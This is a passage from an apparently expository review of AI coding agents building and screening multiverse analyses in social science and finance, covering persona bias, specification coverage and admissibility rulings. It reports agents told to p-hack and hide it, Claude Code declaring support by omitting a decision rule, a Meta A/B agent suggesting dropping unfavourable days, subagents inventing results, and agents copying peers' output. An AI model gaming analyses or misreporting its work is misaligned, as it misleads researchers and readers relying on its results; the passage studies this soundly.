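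Miao and colleagues' figure of 0.028 comes from a simpler comparison that doesn't use the disputed adjustment. But they classed human teams as anti- or pro-immigration by how strongly the teams believed the hypothesis beforehand, which is not the same as a view on immigration law. The 72% is therefore a ratio to an uncertain number. The gap between the agents is more certain because the researchers assigned the personas and held everything else fixed, so the persona must have caused any difference beyond chance. In human teams, by contrast, beliefs, training and habits are hard to separate.

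### Belief compared with a request to search

Bertran and colleagues found a much weaker effect of belief in a larger experiment. They ran 4,946 AI analysts, using four language models and five personas, on three datasets: the football referee data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and a long-running American election survey. The agents used the survey to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Each agent ran one complete analysis and stated whether the results supported the hypothesis.

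Of the five personas, one expected the hypothesis to be false, one was neutral, and one expected it to be true. The fourth was told to search exhaustively for the most supportive analysis that was still defensible, to use one-sided tests, and not to correct for the number of attempts. The fifth was given the same instructions, but was also told to maximise the evidence by any means and to keep this out of the report.

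Agents given the fifth persona, which ordered them to search for support, declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents given the sceptical persona. The gap was 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial, and a methodological screen narrowed it without closing it. But the two personas that only held a belief differed modestly from each other, and on the referee and programming data their p-values were hard to tell apart from those of the neutral persona. The 34- and 66-point gaps therefore measure how well agents follow an order to search for support, and are little evidence of what agents do without one.

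The two experiments may disagree partly because Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand. In the football data, every agent had to estimate the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players. Most agents in the immigration experiment could choose between immigrant stock and flow, and this choice affected the results more than any other. But when Miao and colleagues required every agent to estimate the effect of immigrant stock on a combined score for welfare support, the personas still produced a gap. So a free choice of estimand can't fully explain the disagreement.

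The number of results available to the agent probably matters more. If an agent had to report one of 100 estimates, and these were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest would lie on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, whereas a single draw would have no bias. Specifications run on the same data are far from independent, so the real advantage of choosing among them is smaller, but still considerable. Bertran and colleagues' agents could also try several models before reporting, but they were not required to collect 100 estimates. The agents that were instructed to search shifted their conclusions a lot.

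The personas also differed in content. Miao and colleagues gave their agents a political or scientific conviction, told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, and reminded them ten times. Bertran and colleagues reminded their believer to stick to sound practice. The two experiments also used different models and datasets, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

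### Agents that plan before they see results

A third experiment, in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, reused the immigration data. Claude Code and Codex each did 20 independent runs under each of three prompts. In every run, the agent had to write a research design of up to 750 words before running any analysis, carry it out as written, and cover all six survey questions on welfare. The instructions also mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect.

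One prompt gave the agent the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed the agents' methods but had almost no effect on their estimates. Claude Code included more countries and used simpler models, while Codex kept roughly the same countries and used more complex models. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, a negligible change away from the prompted belief. Neither agent clearly moved towards the design choices that Borjas and Breznau associate with anti-immigration researchers. One would expect this if agents are poor at predicting which choices favour the preferred answer and have to learn it from the results.

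Another prompt openly instructed the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, and Codex's rose from 23.4% to 24.7%. With 20 runs per prompt, neither rise is distinguishable from chance. The experiment gives stronger evidence against a large tilt than against a small one, and a true rise of seven percentage points would still matter to anyone counting significant specifications.

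Claude Code's written verdicts changed far more. It declared support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under the ordinary prompt and in 18 of 20 under the confirmatory one, while Codex's count rose from 3 to 5. Claude Code mostly reached support by leaving out a rule for deciding the verdict. An explicit rule, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of the six survey questions, appeared in 11 of its 20 plans under the ordinary prompt and 8 of 20 under the confirmatory one. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule ended in support, compared with 2 of 9 under the ordinary prompt.

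| Experiment | Analyses per agent | When agents saw results | Effect of a belief alone | Effect of a request for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 100, with one chosen as the headline | After every ten analyses | Opposed headline estimates | Not tested |
| Bertran and colleagues | One reported | While working | Modest | Support 34 to 66 points above the sceptical persona |
| *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* | About 53 for Claude Code, 18 for Codex | After writing a plan | No detectable change in estimates | Little change in estimates, but Claude Code's support rose from 10% to 90% |

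The plan is a plausible reason for the stable estimates, but there are others. The experiment compared agents that had an anti-immigration belief with agents that had none, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a wider gap. The experiment also averaged all the estimates in a run, so picking a favourable headline estimate could not affect the result. The plan did little to constrain Claude Code, which ran about 2.6 times as many models as its own designs implied. Claude Code therefore had room to chase results, but apparently did little of it.

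The change in verdicts is the less worrying kind of bias for readers of a multiverse analysis, because they can compare the conclusion with all the estimates. Someone who reads only the conclusion would get almost opposite messages from the two sets of Claude Code runs, although the estimates behind them were similar.

### Requests in practice

Whether agents comply with a request to manipulate an analysis depends partly on its wording. Asher and co-authors (2026) tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* According to Miao and colleagues' summary, explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary or directional wording shifted the estimates only modestly.

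People already make similar requests at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta interpret A/B tests, which are randomised trials of changes to a product. Staff want their changes to succeed, and in some sessions the agent recommended ways to manufacture a positive result, such as removing data from unfavourable days. One user asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period, and another asked for valid reasons to drop a date that stood in the way of significance. Such prompts occasionally worked. Daley and colleagues don't give a rate, so the problem could be rare, but each extra look at the data now takes seconds and doesn't need an analyst. The team has begun to audit finished sessions for searches across metrics and time periods, and for exclusions that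 someone added after seeing the results.

In this case, the preferred answer came from the user, and the agent helped to find it. In two case studies of AI research, the agents had an incentive of their own, and nobody pressed them for a particular finding. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and $3,000 of model use. They asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference, and a positive result would have helped the agents meet that standard. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand, 7 expected the agents to cherry-pick or p-hack.

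After reading the logs and the code, the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive. Both agents started with marketable claims but dropped them for negative findings when the evidence went against them. Subagents, to which the main agents delegated tasks, invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents had instructions to check their work and caught all five cases. A rerun of one project with a different model also ended in an honestly reported negative finding. Two projects are a small sample, and neither involved choosing among hundreds of ready-made estimates, which is where Miao and colleagues saw beliefs have an effect.

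The papers were still weak, partly because of what the agents had chosen to test. In a project on personality traits in language models, the expert who reviewed the agent's paper thought that its five main traits looked hand-picked and that the results came from choices made after the fact. The agent's own automated reviewer had made a similar complaint, calling the traits "the friendliest possible case". An agent that reports every experiment it ran may still have chosen experiments that were likely to give a favourable result.

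## What sets built by AI models leave out

An agent with no preferred answer can still build a skewed specification set, because language models learn from much the same published research and tend to use the same standard methods. Bertran and colleagues warn that the agents in their experiment may share blind spots from their training data. If every agent makes the same choice at some step of the analysis, readers can't tell from the results that there was an alternative. If that alternative would have moved the estimates in the opposite direction, leaving it out skews the set.

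### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of the specification space that a specification set includes. Nobody can compute it directly, because the space contains options that no one has written down. A researcher can only compute the share of some other list that the set includes, and that share falls if the list grows.

The figure also depends on whether one counts options or specifications. A set that includes two of the three options at each of ten forks covers 67% of the options but only 1.7% of the specifications, since (2/3)¹⁰ is about 0.017.

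Two independent lists can be used to estimate roughly how many options both miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one analyst lists 20 options, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's options, so the second list probably contains about half of all options, which puts the total at about 30. Together the lists contain 25 different options, so about five are missing from both. But two models with the same habits would produce lists that overlap heavily, and the estimate would be too low. A list from people is a better test of what models have in common, and the best such list comes from finance.

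### A pilot with 150 agents

Gao and Xiao modelled their pilot on the finance study with 164 human teams. They ran 100 of the 150 Claude Code agents on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. The data covered every trade and change in the best quoted prices from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks an index of large American companies. Each of the six hypotheses stated that one feature of this market had not changed: its efficiency, two versions of the gap between buying and selling prices, trading volume, volatility, and the effect of trades on the price. For each hypothesis, an agent had to propose a measure, estimate its average yearly change and test whether that change differed from zero. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from one another because some agents in trial runs without isolation had found and copied other agents' output.

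In the first stage, the agents worked alone and disagreed widely, mostly because they made different choices at a few forks. Those that measured volume in dollars found a median rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. This fork accounted for 95% of the variance in the volume estimates, and all 150 estimates were statistically significant.

Results were similar for market efficiency. In an efficient market, past price changes do not help to predict the next one. Two common tests of this are autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each return and the one before it, and the variance ratio, which compares price movements over long and short intervals. Among the agents that used autocorrelation, the median change was −0.6% a year for those that kept the sign of the correlation and +1.6% for those that took its absolute value.

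The choice of test depended heavily on the model. Of the Sonnet agents, 87% used autocorrelation, while all of the Opus agents used variance ratios instead. Overall, 58% of the agents used autocorrelation because Gao and Xiao ran twice as many Sonnet agents as Opus agents. With equal numbers, the figure would have been about 44%, and a set built by Opus agents alone would have left out autocorrelation.

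The first stage was also given to OpenAI's Codex. Of the 35 Codex agents that finished, 34 counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who relied on Codex to build the set would have seen almost no sign that volume could also be measured in dollars, or that doing so might change the direction of the answer.

Mixing models would help with gaps like these, but not with gaps that all the models share. All 150 agents estimated the yearly change with a trend regression, which fits a straight line through the measure over time. None used the relative-change method, which averages the percentage changes from one period to the next, although 58% of the teams in the human study did. Gao and Xiao caution that their instructions may explain part of this difference, because they asked the agents for an average yearly change and a test against no change, which favours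 a trend regression.

In the second stage, each agent revised its work after reading reviews by one Sonnet agent and one Opus agent. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the estimates) changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Overall, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

In the third stage, the agents read the five highest-rated reports and revised again. Within the measures on which they converged, the interquartile range fell by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation, and the volume results support them. After reading the same five reports, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A convincing argument for one measure should have moved the agents in one direction. A builder pooling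 several agents' ideas should therefore collect them before the agents see one another's work.

### Human teams and a model on the same task

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, went back to the original finance task, which makes the comparison with people much closer. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions as the 164 human teams and ran it 158 times. The data, 720 million trades in a European stock-index future, were confidential, so the model received only a description of them and wrote code for the researchers to run locally. In a separate step, the same model read each finished program and matched its choices to the forks and options in the human study. For market efficiency, the choices compare as follows:

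| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a trend regression | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Use daily observations | 32% | 1% |
| Remove or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Drop trades near the open and close | 24% | 0% |
| Exclude certain days | 16% | 1% |
| Measure efficiency by a variance ratio | 63% | 71% |

The instructions can't explain why the relative-change method is missing here, because the human teams had the same instructions. The preference for trend regressions is not limited to one model, since earlier OpenAI models made choices similar to GPT-5.2's, and Gao and Xiao's agents ran on models from a different company.

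For this hypothesis, the human study lists 21 options at seven forks, which combine into 1,440 specifications. At least one human team used each option. The AI runs used 15 of the 21 options (71%), one of them in only a single run, and those 15 combine into only 60 specifications (4%). The human teams ran at most 164 of the 1,440 specifications, but the options they used could have produced all of them. The model varied more than the human teams in at least one choice. When it tested whether clients' share of trading had changed, its runs split almost evenly between counting contracts and counting euros, while 70% of the human teams counted contracts.

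The middle 80% of the AI estimates also covered a narrower range than the middle 80% of the human estimates on five of the six hypotheses. For market efficiency, the range was 7.5 percentage points for the AI runs and 27.3 for the human teams. The exception was the proportion of client trades made through market orders, where the AI range was far wider. The middle half of the AI estimates was clearly narrower on only three hypotheses, so much of the difference comes from the model's lack of extreme results.

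The model's estimates can be less spread out than the human teams' and also centre on a different value. Huang and colleagues matched each human or AI analysis to the closest of the 1,440 specifications. In the matched specifications, the median yearly change in market efficiency was 3.5% for the AI runs and −4.8% for the human teams, mainly because the model chose trend regressions more often. A set built from the model's choices would therefore have tended to give the opposite answer, even without a persona or a request for a particular result. The estimates that the AI runs and human teams originally reported were much closer, with medians of −0.2% and −1.1% respectively.

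There may be good reason to leave out some of the missing specifications. According to Huang and colleagues, scaling an average of daily relative changes up to a full year biases the estimate downwards, sometimes drastically. But this justifies only part of the omission. Of the 164 human teams, 95 used relative changes and 52 used daily observations, so at least 43 must have used relative changes over longer periods, where the bias is smaller.

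The AI models may also have left out data cleaning because they had never seen the data. A person who has plotted the data has more reason to suspect outliers, and agents that can explore it might clean it more often. The comparison is uneven, too, because the human choices come from a questionnaire and the AI choices from code. Poor work by the human teams is a less likely explanation, since the eight teams that ranked highest on credentials, reproducibility and peer ratings had medians close to those of the full human sample, though eight is a small number.

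### Running the same model again

A builder might try to widen a set by running one model many times. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested how much results vary when the request stays the same. They used six models from three companies, two prompt styles and four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. The task was to combine files on government appointments in a Canadian province, work out who had been reappointed, calculate reappointment rates and fit a regression.

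Runs with identical settings gave different estimates, even at temperature zero. The regression slopes differed in sign as well as size, although most were statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace to how the programs prepared the data. For example, programs differed in how they ordered tied records and whether they kept rows with no organisation name. Few analysts would think to list these choices, so repeated runs can uncover options missing from a planned list. But runs in the same cluster probably made the same choices, so a hundred runs may contain only a handful of different analyses.

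When the models' reappointment rates differed from those in a human analysis of the same files, they were nearly always lower. The lower rates are not necessarily wrong, because the human analysis was only one defensible version. But pooling all six models would not have cancelled out the differences, since nearly all of them were in the same direction.

### Coverage of experts' lists

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage against an expert-approved list of analysis decisions. Eleven data analysts independently analysed 12 research questions, each paired with a dataset. GPT-4 then suggested further options, and the analysts judged these along with one another's choices. The final list had 536 decisions of three kinds: which concepts to include, how to turn data columns into variables for those concepts, and which statistical model to use.

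The researchers then ran language models on each question and measured how much of the list ten runs would cover. The models covered less than 27% of the ways to construct variables and less than 13% of the statistical models. They did better at picking relevant concepts, which the column names often suggested. Agents that could explore the data step by step covered more than models that wrote an analysis in a single pass, but they still missed much of the list.

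These percentages are for 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models write far more elaborate analyses. The test was hard because the models had to write a single complete analysis each time rather than several alternatives, but it was also lenient because GPT-4 had helped write the list.

Models that scored higher on a coding test also tended to propose more valid decisions, but the link between coding skill and coverage was weaker. Gu and colleagues suggest that training rewards a model for getting one solution right, not for finding several. This finding may have held up better than others, since GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, still used only one of the three ways to estimate a change in market efficiency.

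People reading the output can't be relied on to supply the analyses it leaves out. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 participants AI-generated analyses in an experiment based on BLADE's approved decisions. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely suggested a specific alternative to the agent's choices. Those who saw several analyses ended up with beliefs closer to the median of all the results than those who saw a single extreme one. So showing people more of a set helps them interpret it, but they are unlikely to notice what it lacks.

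### What a codebook misses

When researchers compare finished analyses using a codebook, a fixed list of decision types, the comparison leaves out any choice that isn't on the list. Bertran and colleagues' codebook had 21 slots, and a third of the decisions in 207 analyses of the football referee data, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell outside it.

Balaji and colleagues used ForkSCOPE, their system for recovering forks from code, on 204 of these analyses and 19 by human teams from the original referee study. The 223 analyses contained 3,946 separate decisions, about 18 each. Merging those that did the same thing left 777 options at 317 forks. These included at least ten of the eleven main decision points in Bertran and colleagues' codebook. But the codebook had no counterpart for 60% of the decision points that analyses reached most often, including several that more than half of the analyses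 reached.

The total of 317 forks is uncertain, since repeated runs on identical input gave between about 281 and 317. Balaji and colleagues think the true number is probably lower, because the system keeps options separate in unclear cases. The well-used forks are much more stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached in one build reappeared identically in a second, independent build.

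Most of the 317 forks are rarely reached or have one dominant option. To find the forks that matter for disagreement, Balaji and colleagues calculate each fork's effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of the options' squared shares. An even split between two options gives 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. They classify only 17 forks as pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reach the fork and its effective number of options is above 1.5.

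A shorter list may therefore be enough for some purposes. In analyses held back for testing, the 17 pivotal forks explained 26% of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, and a wider group of 36 forks explained 29%. The choice that mattered most was how to calculate the standard errors. But both groups explained less than 10% of the variation in the size of the effect. Leaving out rare forks would also hide a few choices with a clear link to the outcome, such as dropping a sensitive control variable, which only 22 analyses did.

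The extra decision points vary in importance, so the 60% figure does not measure the share of the specification space that the codebook missed. Switching off a program's warnings, for example, would not change an estimate, but a search through specifications that took place outside the submitted code would matter a great deal to a reader.

The written reports also leave things out. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions, more than one per analysis, appeared only in the code. This rate is uncertain because it roughly doubled when a different model did the reading, and nobody has established which reading was more accurate. A critic who wants to know what a set contains needs the code, because working from the prose alone would miss many more decisions. It recovered only about 64% of those in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones.

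### Whether people and agents find the same forks

One objection is that agents and people mostly find the same forks wherever researchers can compare them. Gao and Xiao's agents differed over the same choices as finance researchers do, including how to measure volume and how to weight trades. Miao and colleagues report that the families of statistical model their agents used overlapped by about 80% with those the human teams used. Balaji and colleagues found that adding the 19 human analyses to the AI ones barely changed the map of forks, and they conclude that the two groups largely agree on its structure.

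The evidence from the map is weaker than it looks. Balaji and colleagues compared the map built from AI analyses alone with the one that also included human analyses, using an index that equals 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The index was 0.87 for options and 0.76 for forks. Rerunning the system on the same input gave only 0.62 for forks, so adding the human analyses changed the forks no more than chance variation between runs did. But the index can only compare items that are in both maps, so a fork that only the human teams used would hardly affect it. Only 19 of the 223 analyses were human, and Balaji and colleagues warn against using them to judge which decisions each group favours.

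A model can also face the same forks as human teams and still leave out many of the options. In the finance comparison, the model and the human teams faced the same seven forks by design, but the model never used relative changes, removed an outlier or dropped the trades near the open and close. The reply is most convincing for forks where agents disagree, because their disagreement makes those forks visible, and least convincing where agents all do the same thing. A system that recovers forks from finished analyses can't recover an option that none of the analyses took, so the option has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a human study or from a second vendor's model, as Gao and Xiao tried.

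The easiest way to raise coverage is to ask a model for more options, but many of them may be bad. The BLADE analysts unanimously approved fewer than a third of the concepts and ways of constructing variables that GPT-4 suggested.

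## Who decides which specifications are admissible

Before a multiverse analysis runs, someone has to decide which proposed specifications are admissible. Whoever controls this admissibility screen can shape the set as much as whoever proposes the specifications. If the screen rejects every specification that pushes the result in one direction, the remaining ones will agree, and the builder can truthfully report that the finding held in every admissible analysis.

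### The conditions for entry

Simonsohn and colleagues set three conditions for including a specification:

- It is justified in theory, so it really tests the hypothesis in question.
- It is statistically valid, so the method suits the data.
- It is not redundant, so no other specification in the set does practically the same thing.

Redundancy is the easiest criterion to judge. Researchers often add 1 to a variable before taking its logarithm. Adding 1.1 instead would give almost the same result, so the set of specifications should include only one of these options. Theory and statistical validity leave much more room for disagreement.

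Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, explain their decision on each option for the hurricane study. They admitted a linear regression on the logarithm of deaths because they doubted that a published simulation study's advice against using it for counts applied to real data. They rejected a model designed for data with many zeros, partly because only 10% of the hurricanes had caused no deaths. They also left out tropical storms, which have gendered names too and would have more than doubled the sample. They thought including these storms would be sensible, but they wanted a typical demonstration, and most researchers can't expand their data so easily.

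A dispute about admissibility matters only when the competing sets of specifications lead to different conclusions. Critics of the original hurricane study disagreed about what a valid analysis would be. One wanted to add an interaction between a storm's intensity and the damage it caused, while another wanted to leave damage out. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that the finding can be judged without settling this disagreement, because even in specifications that treat damage as the original study did, almost any other arbitrary change makes the result non-significant.

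### Options that are not interchangeable

Del Giudice and Gangestad complain that researchers who publish multiverse analyses rarely explain why they treat the options at a fork as interchangeable. Options can differ in how well they measure something, in which effect they estimate, and in how precisely they estimate it. This gives three types of decision:

- **Type E (equivalent).** The options are similar enough in all these respects that the choice is arbitrary. They belong in the same set.
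- **Type N (not equivalent).** Evidence or theory favours one option. The others should stay out, or go into a separate analysis if they answer a question of their own.
- **Type U (uncertain).** The options may well differ, but nobody knows which is better. The builder should run them separately and treat the results as exploratory.

Including every possible specification can make the informative analyses hard to find. Suppose an analysis has five forks with two options each, and one option at each fork is clearly better. If the builder treats these choices as arbitrary and includes every combination, only one of the 32 (3%) uses the better option at every fork. With three options at each fork, the share falls to 0.4%. Del Giudice and Gangestad call the resulting sets "black holes" because they look exhaustive while their medians mostly reflect bad analyses.

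They give the example of a 2019 study by Orben and Przybylski on teenagers' well-being and digital technology, which measured well-being with more than 15,000 combinations of questionnaire items. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, so about 80% of the variation in its scores was signal rather than noise. A single item's reliability was about 0.14. Noisy measures weaken correlations, so filling a set of specifications with them can make a real association look negligible.

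### Controlling for a variable measured after treatment

It is often hard to decide whether to control for a variable that the treatment may have changed. Del Giudice and Gangestad illustrate this with an invented study of whether inflammation causes depression. The researchers want to estimate the direct effect of inflammation on depression, and their data include fatigue, which inflammation can cause.

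If inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression, fatigue is a mediator. Controlling for it removes the part of inflammation's effect that runs through fatigue, which is correct for estimating the direct effect but not the total effect. If depression instead causes fatigue, fatigue is a collider, a common result of inflammation and depression, and controlling for it creates a misleading association between them. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to be tired because they are depressed, so inflammation looks less harmful than it is.

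The three conditions do not settle whether to include fatigue. Including it and leaving it out are clearly not redundant, but which is theoretically justified and statistically valid depends on the causal model. The decision is Type N if researchers know the model and Type U if they do not. In this example, the data cannot show which model is correct, because both predict the same pattern of correlations.

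Del Giudice and Gangestad simulated data on 300 people, with fatigue as a collider and a true direct effect of 0.20 standard deviations. They built one set of specifications mechanically by combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 combinations of control variables and four rules for outliers. For comparison, they assessed each fork by their own criteria and kept two equivalent measures of inflammation and three equivalent outlier rules. They ran the six resulting specifications once without fatigue and once with it.

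| Specification set | Specifications | Median estimate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,216 | 0.01 | 27%, in both directions |
| Fatigue left out | 6 | 0.15 | All 6 |
| Fatigue controlled for | 6 | −0.02 | None |

A reader of the large set would probably conclude that inflammation has no effect. The six correct specifications do show an effect, though imperfect measurement keeps their estimates below 0.20.

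The small sets are also easy to abuse. A builder who wants a null result can declare fatigue a mediator and publish only the six specifications that control for it, all of which agree. Del Giudice and Gangestad anticipate this objection and answer that a builder has to justify each classification with evidence or theory. That requirement constrains the builder when one option is plainly worse, but much less when both causal models are defensible, as they are here. Publishing both sets is then safer.

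### A screen run by an AI agent

Gao and Xiao handed the screening to an AI agent. Their system for auditing published papers, which they call agentic multiverse analysis, has five main steps:

1. **Reproduce.** An agent rebuilds the paper's main analysis. It must come within 15% of the published estimates before anything else starts, and in practice the differences were no larger than rounding. A person checks beforehand which estimates count as the paper's headline results.
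2. **Enumerate.** Another agent lists every plausible option at every fork, including ones it suspects are wrong. It has to name the data each option would use, and it has instructions not to judge validity.
3. **Screen.** A separate agent applies the three conditions and grades each option valid, questionable or invalid, with a written reason. Its instructions are to judge the paper's own choices as severely as any others. It also decides which forks to cross, sets a default for the rest, and chooses the significance test that will count.
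4. **Run.** An agent writes a script that estimates every specification on the approved list. If one turns out to be infeasible, the script must record a failure instead of substituting something similar.
5. **Review.** An agent that did not write the code checks it against the approved options and recalculates three specifications picked at random. Serious errors send the code back for repair.

Further agents compare the results with the authors' statements and write a report. Across the ten papers, the review step found five errors serious enough to block the results and 41 other major errors. In one case, an agent had labelled as a randomization test an invalid procedure that would have produced plausible but wrong p-values.

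The agents proposed 1,857 options. The screening agent rated 952 of them valid (51%), 624 questionable (34%) and 281 invalid (15%). It excluded the invalid options and flagged the questionable ones. A limited number of the questionable options entered the grids as extra specifications.

Besides rejecting options, the agent picked the four to eight forks to cross for each paper, which kept the total for the ten papers to 1,755 estimates. A valid option could therefore be missing from the results because the agent had held that option's fork at a default.

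The agent made these decisions before any alternative estimate existed, so it could not choose options based on their results. But it could prefer some methods to others, and its preferences affected how many specifications supported each paper.

| Paper | Kept the published sign | Survived | Decisive ruling or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | No controls measured after treatment |
| B | 72% | 9% | Standard errors based on the units that received treatment |
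| C | 95% | 3% | Standard errors based on the areas that received treatment |
| D (two outcomes) | 99% and 40% | 78% and 7% | No subsample based on a choice made after treatment |
| E | 22% | 0% | No comparisons with units already treated |
| F (two analyses) | 100% and 68% | 67% and 20% | Mathematical form of the treatment variable |
| G | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning and a test suited to few treated groups |
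| H | 77% | 0% | A test that redraws the random assignment |
| I | 64% | 10% | A control for diverging trends in every specification |
| J | 93% | 47% | A placebo test on an earlier period |

Gao and Xiao drew only five of the ten papers at random, so these rates are not an estimate of how robust the journal's papers are. A low survival rate can also mean that a study had too little data to detect its effect reliably.

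The screening agent ruled the headline choices in Papers A, C and D invalid. Paper A controlled for variables measured after the policy change it was studying. Two of these variables jumped at the date of the change, which suggests the policy had affected them, though both p-values were only just below 0.05. Without the controls, the median estimate was about half the published one. The system treats such controls as invalid for any headline analysis, whereas Del Giudice and Gangestad would first ask what causal role each variable plays and whether the researchers wanted the direct or the total effect.

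The case against Paper C's choice is stronger. The treatment applied to whole areas, but Paper C calculated standard errors as if smaller units had received it independently. A thousand people in one area provide much less evidence about a policy than a thousand people treated independently. When the agents clustered the standard errors by area, the p-value of the published specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The estimates themselves held up well, with a median about 1.2 times the published figure.

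Paper D relied on a flawed subsample to interpret its findings. The subsample selected units by a choice they made after the treatment, which removed nearly all the treated observations from the later period.

Authors' explanations of their choices can help in screening specifications, but they are often missing. Gao and Xiao found that the ten papers barely discussed many of the choices that mattered most. When authors identified an important choice and defended it, the results often supported them. Assurances without a defense were less reliable. Five papers made an explicit claim about a particular choice or check that did not hold up in their own data. One of these claims was that basing standard errors on the assigned groups made no difference.

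### Rulings that change the result

For Paper A, a ruling about a placebo window determined whether the whole specification curve was statistically significant. The paper compares behaviour just before and just after a policy began. To test the curve, the system assigns the policy false start dates and checks how often they give equally strong results.

The original false dates were close to the true one, so most of the samples around them included the true date. A real effect could therefore show up in the placebo results and make the actual curve look less unusual. At the review step, the system moved the false dates further away and used 172 of them. The p-value for the median estimate fell from 0.09 to 0.035, and the p-value for the share of positive, significant estimates fell from 0.12 to 0.006.

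The reason for the change was sound, but the change came after the script had run and results were available. Another model judging the same options rejected this kind of test altogether. Gao and Xiao present their result as one defensible ruling and note that the direction of the effect, positive in all 216 specifications, does not depend on that ruling.

The choice of significance test mattered just as much for Paper H, whose treatment was randomly assigned. The screening agent chose a test that redraws the assignment many times and counts how often chance alone gives an estimate as large as the real one. None of the 180 specifications was significant under this test, and the smallest p-value was 0.12. But the bootstrap used in Paper H, which is suited to small numbers of groups, still gave a significant result for the paper's own specification.

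There was a separate reason to doubt that specification. When the agents redrew the assignment with no effect built in, the specification still produced an average estimate about four-fifths the size of the published one. Correcting the comparison removed this bias and cut the estimate by about 40%. Someone who disputes the choice of test would still have to explain the bias.

Paper J shows why a survival rate can mislead even when nobody disputes the test. Its conclusion survived in 91 of 192 specifications (47%), but 90 of those 91 failed a placebo test because they showed an apparent effect before the action that was supposed to cause it. In the published analysis, a single observation also had nearly all the weight in the control group.

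Half of the 192 specifications compared each unit with itself over time. The conclusion survived in only one of these 96 specifications, but in 90 of the other 96. Admitting only the within-unit comparisons would therefore have given a survival rate of 1%, and excluding them would have given 94%. The reported 47% is the average of the two. The within-unit comparisons did well on the placebo test, which is a reason to prefer the 1% figure.

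### How far reviewers agree

It would matter less who did the screening if experts largely agreed on what is valid. Miao and colleagues tested for such agreement on the headline analyses from their persona experiment. They asked reviewers whether an analysis contained a methodological error so serious that its estimate should not be trusted. The reviewers saw a summary of the outcome, sample, controls, model and standard errors, about as detailed as a typical published description.

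An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), with no significant difference between opposing personas. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field then reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers per analysis, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%), and 69% of all individual verdicts were passes.

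The human reviewers agreed much less than these pass rates suggest. Average agreement between pairs of reviewers was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Miao and colleagues preferred AC1 to the more common Cohen's kappa because kappa can be very low when most items pass, even if reviewers usually agree.

At a pass rate of 69%, an AC1 of 0.30 means that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Two people who passed 69% of the analyses at random would agree about 57% of the time. AC1 is as high as 0.30 because its formula uses a lower level of chance agreement, about 43% here. The reviewers evidently shared a tendency to pass analyses but agreed little on which ones to reject.

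The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), with an AC1 of 0.52. A reviewer that passed every analysis would have matched the majority on 31. With only 40 analyses, the three-analysis difference could easily be due to chance, but the comparison gives little reason to think the AI reviewer could identify the analyses that most experts would reject.

Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results, and scored it on 13 aspects of method. It passed 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%), rejecting some for invented results or for estimating the wrong quantity. It rejected about 22% of runs in which the agent's persona was neutral or merely included a belief, compared with 53% to 57% of runs in which the agent was told to look for support.

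This auditor could see when an agent had searched for favourable results, which a reviewer with only a summary cannot. But it may also have rejected some usable specifications, because it marked agents down for searching and for overstating their findings. Both are good reasons to distrust a single reported result. They matter less in a multiverse analysis, where a valid specification remains valid however the agent found it.

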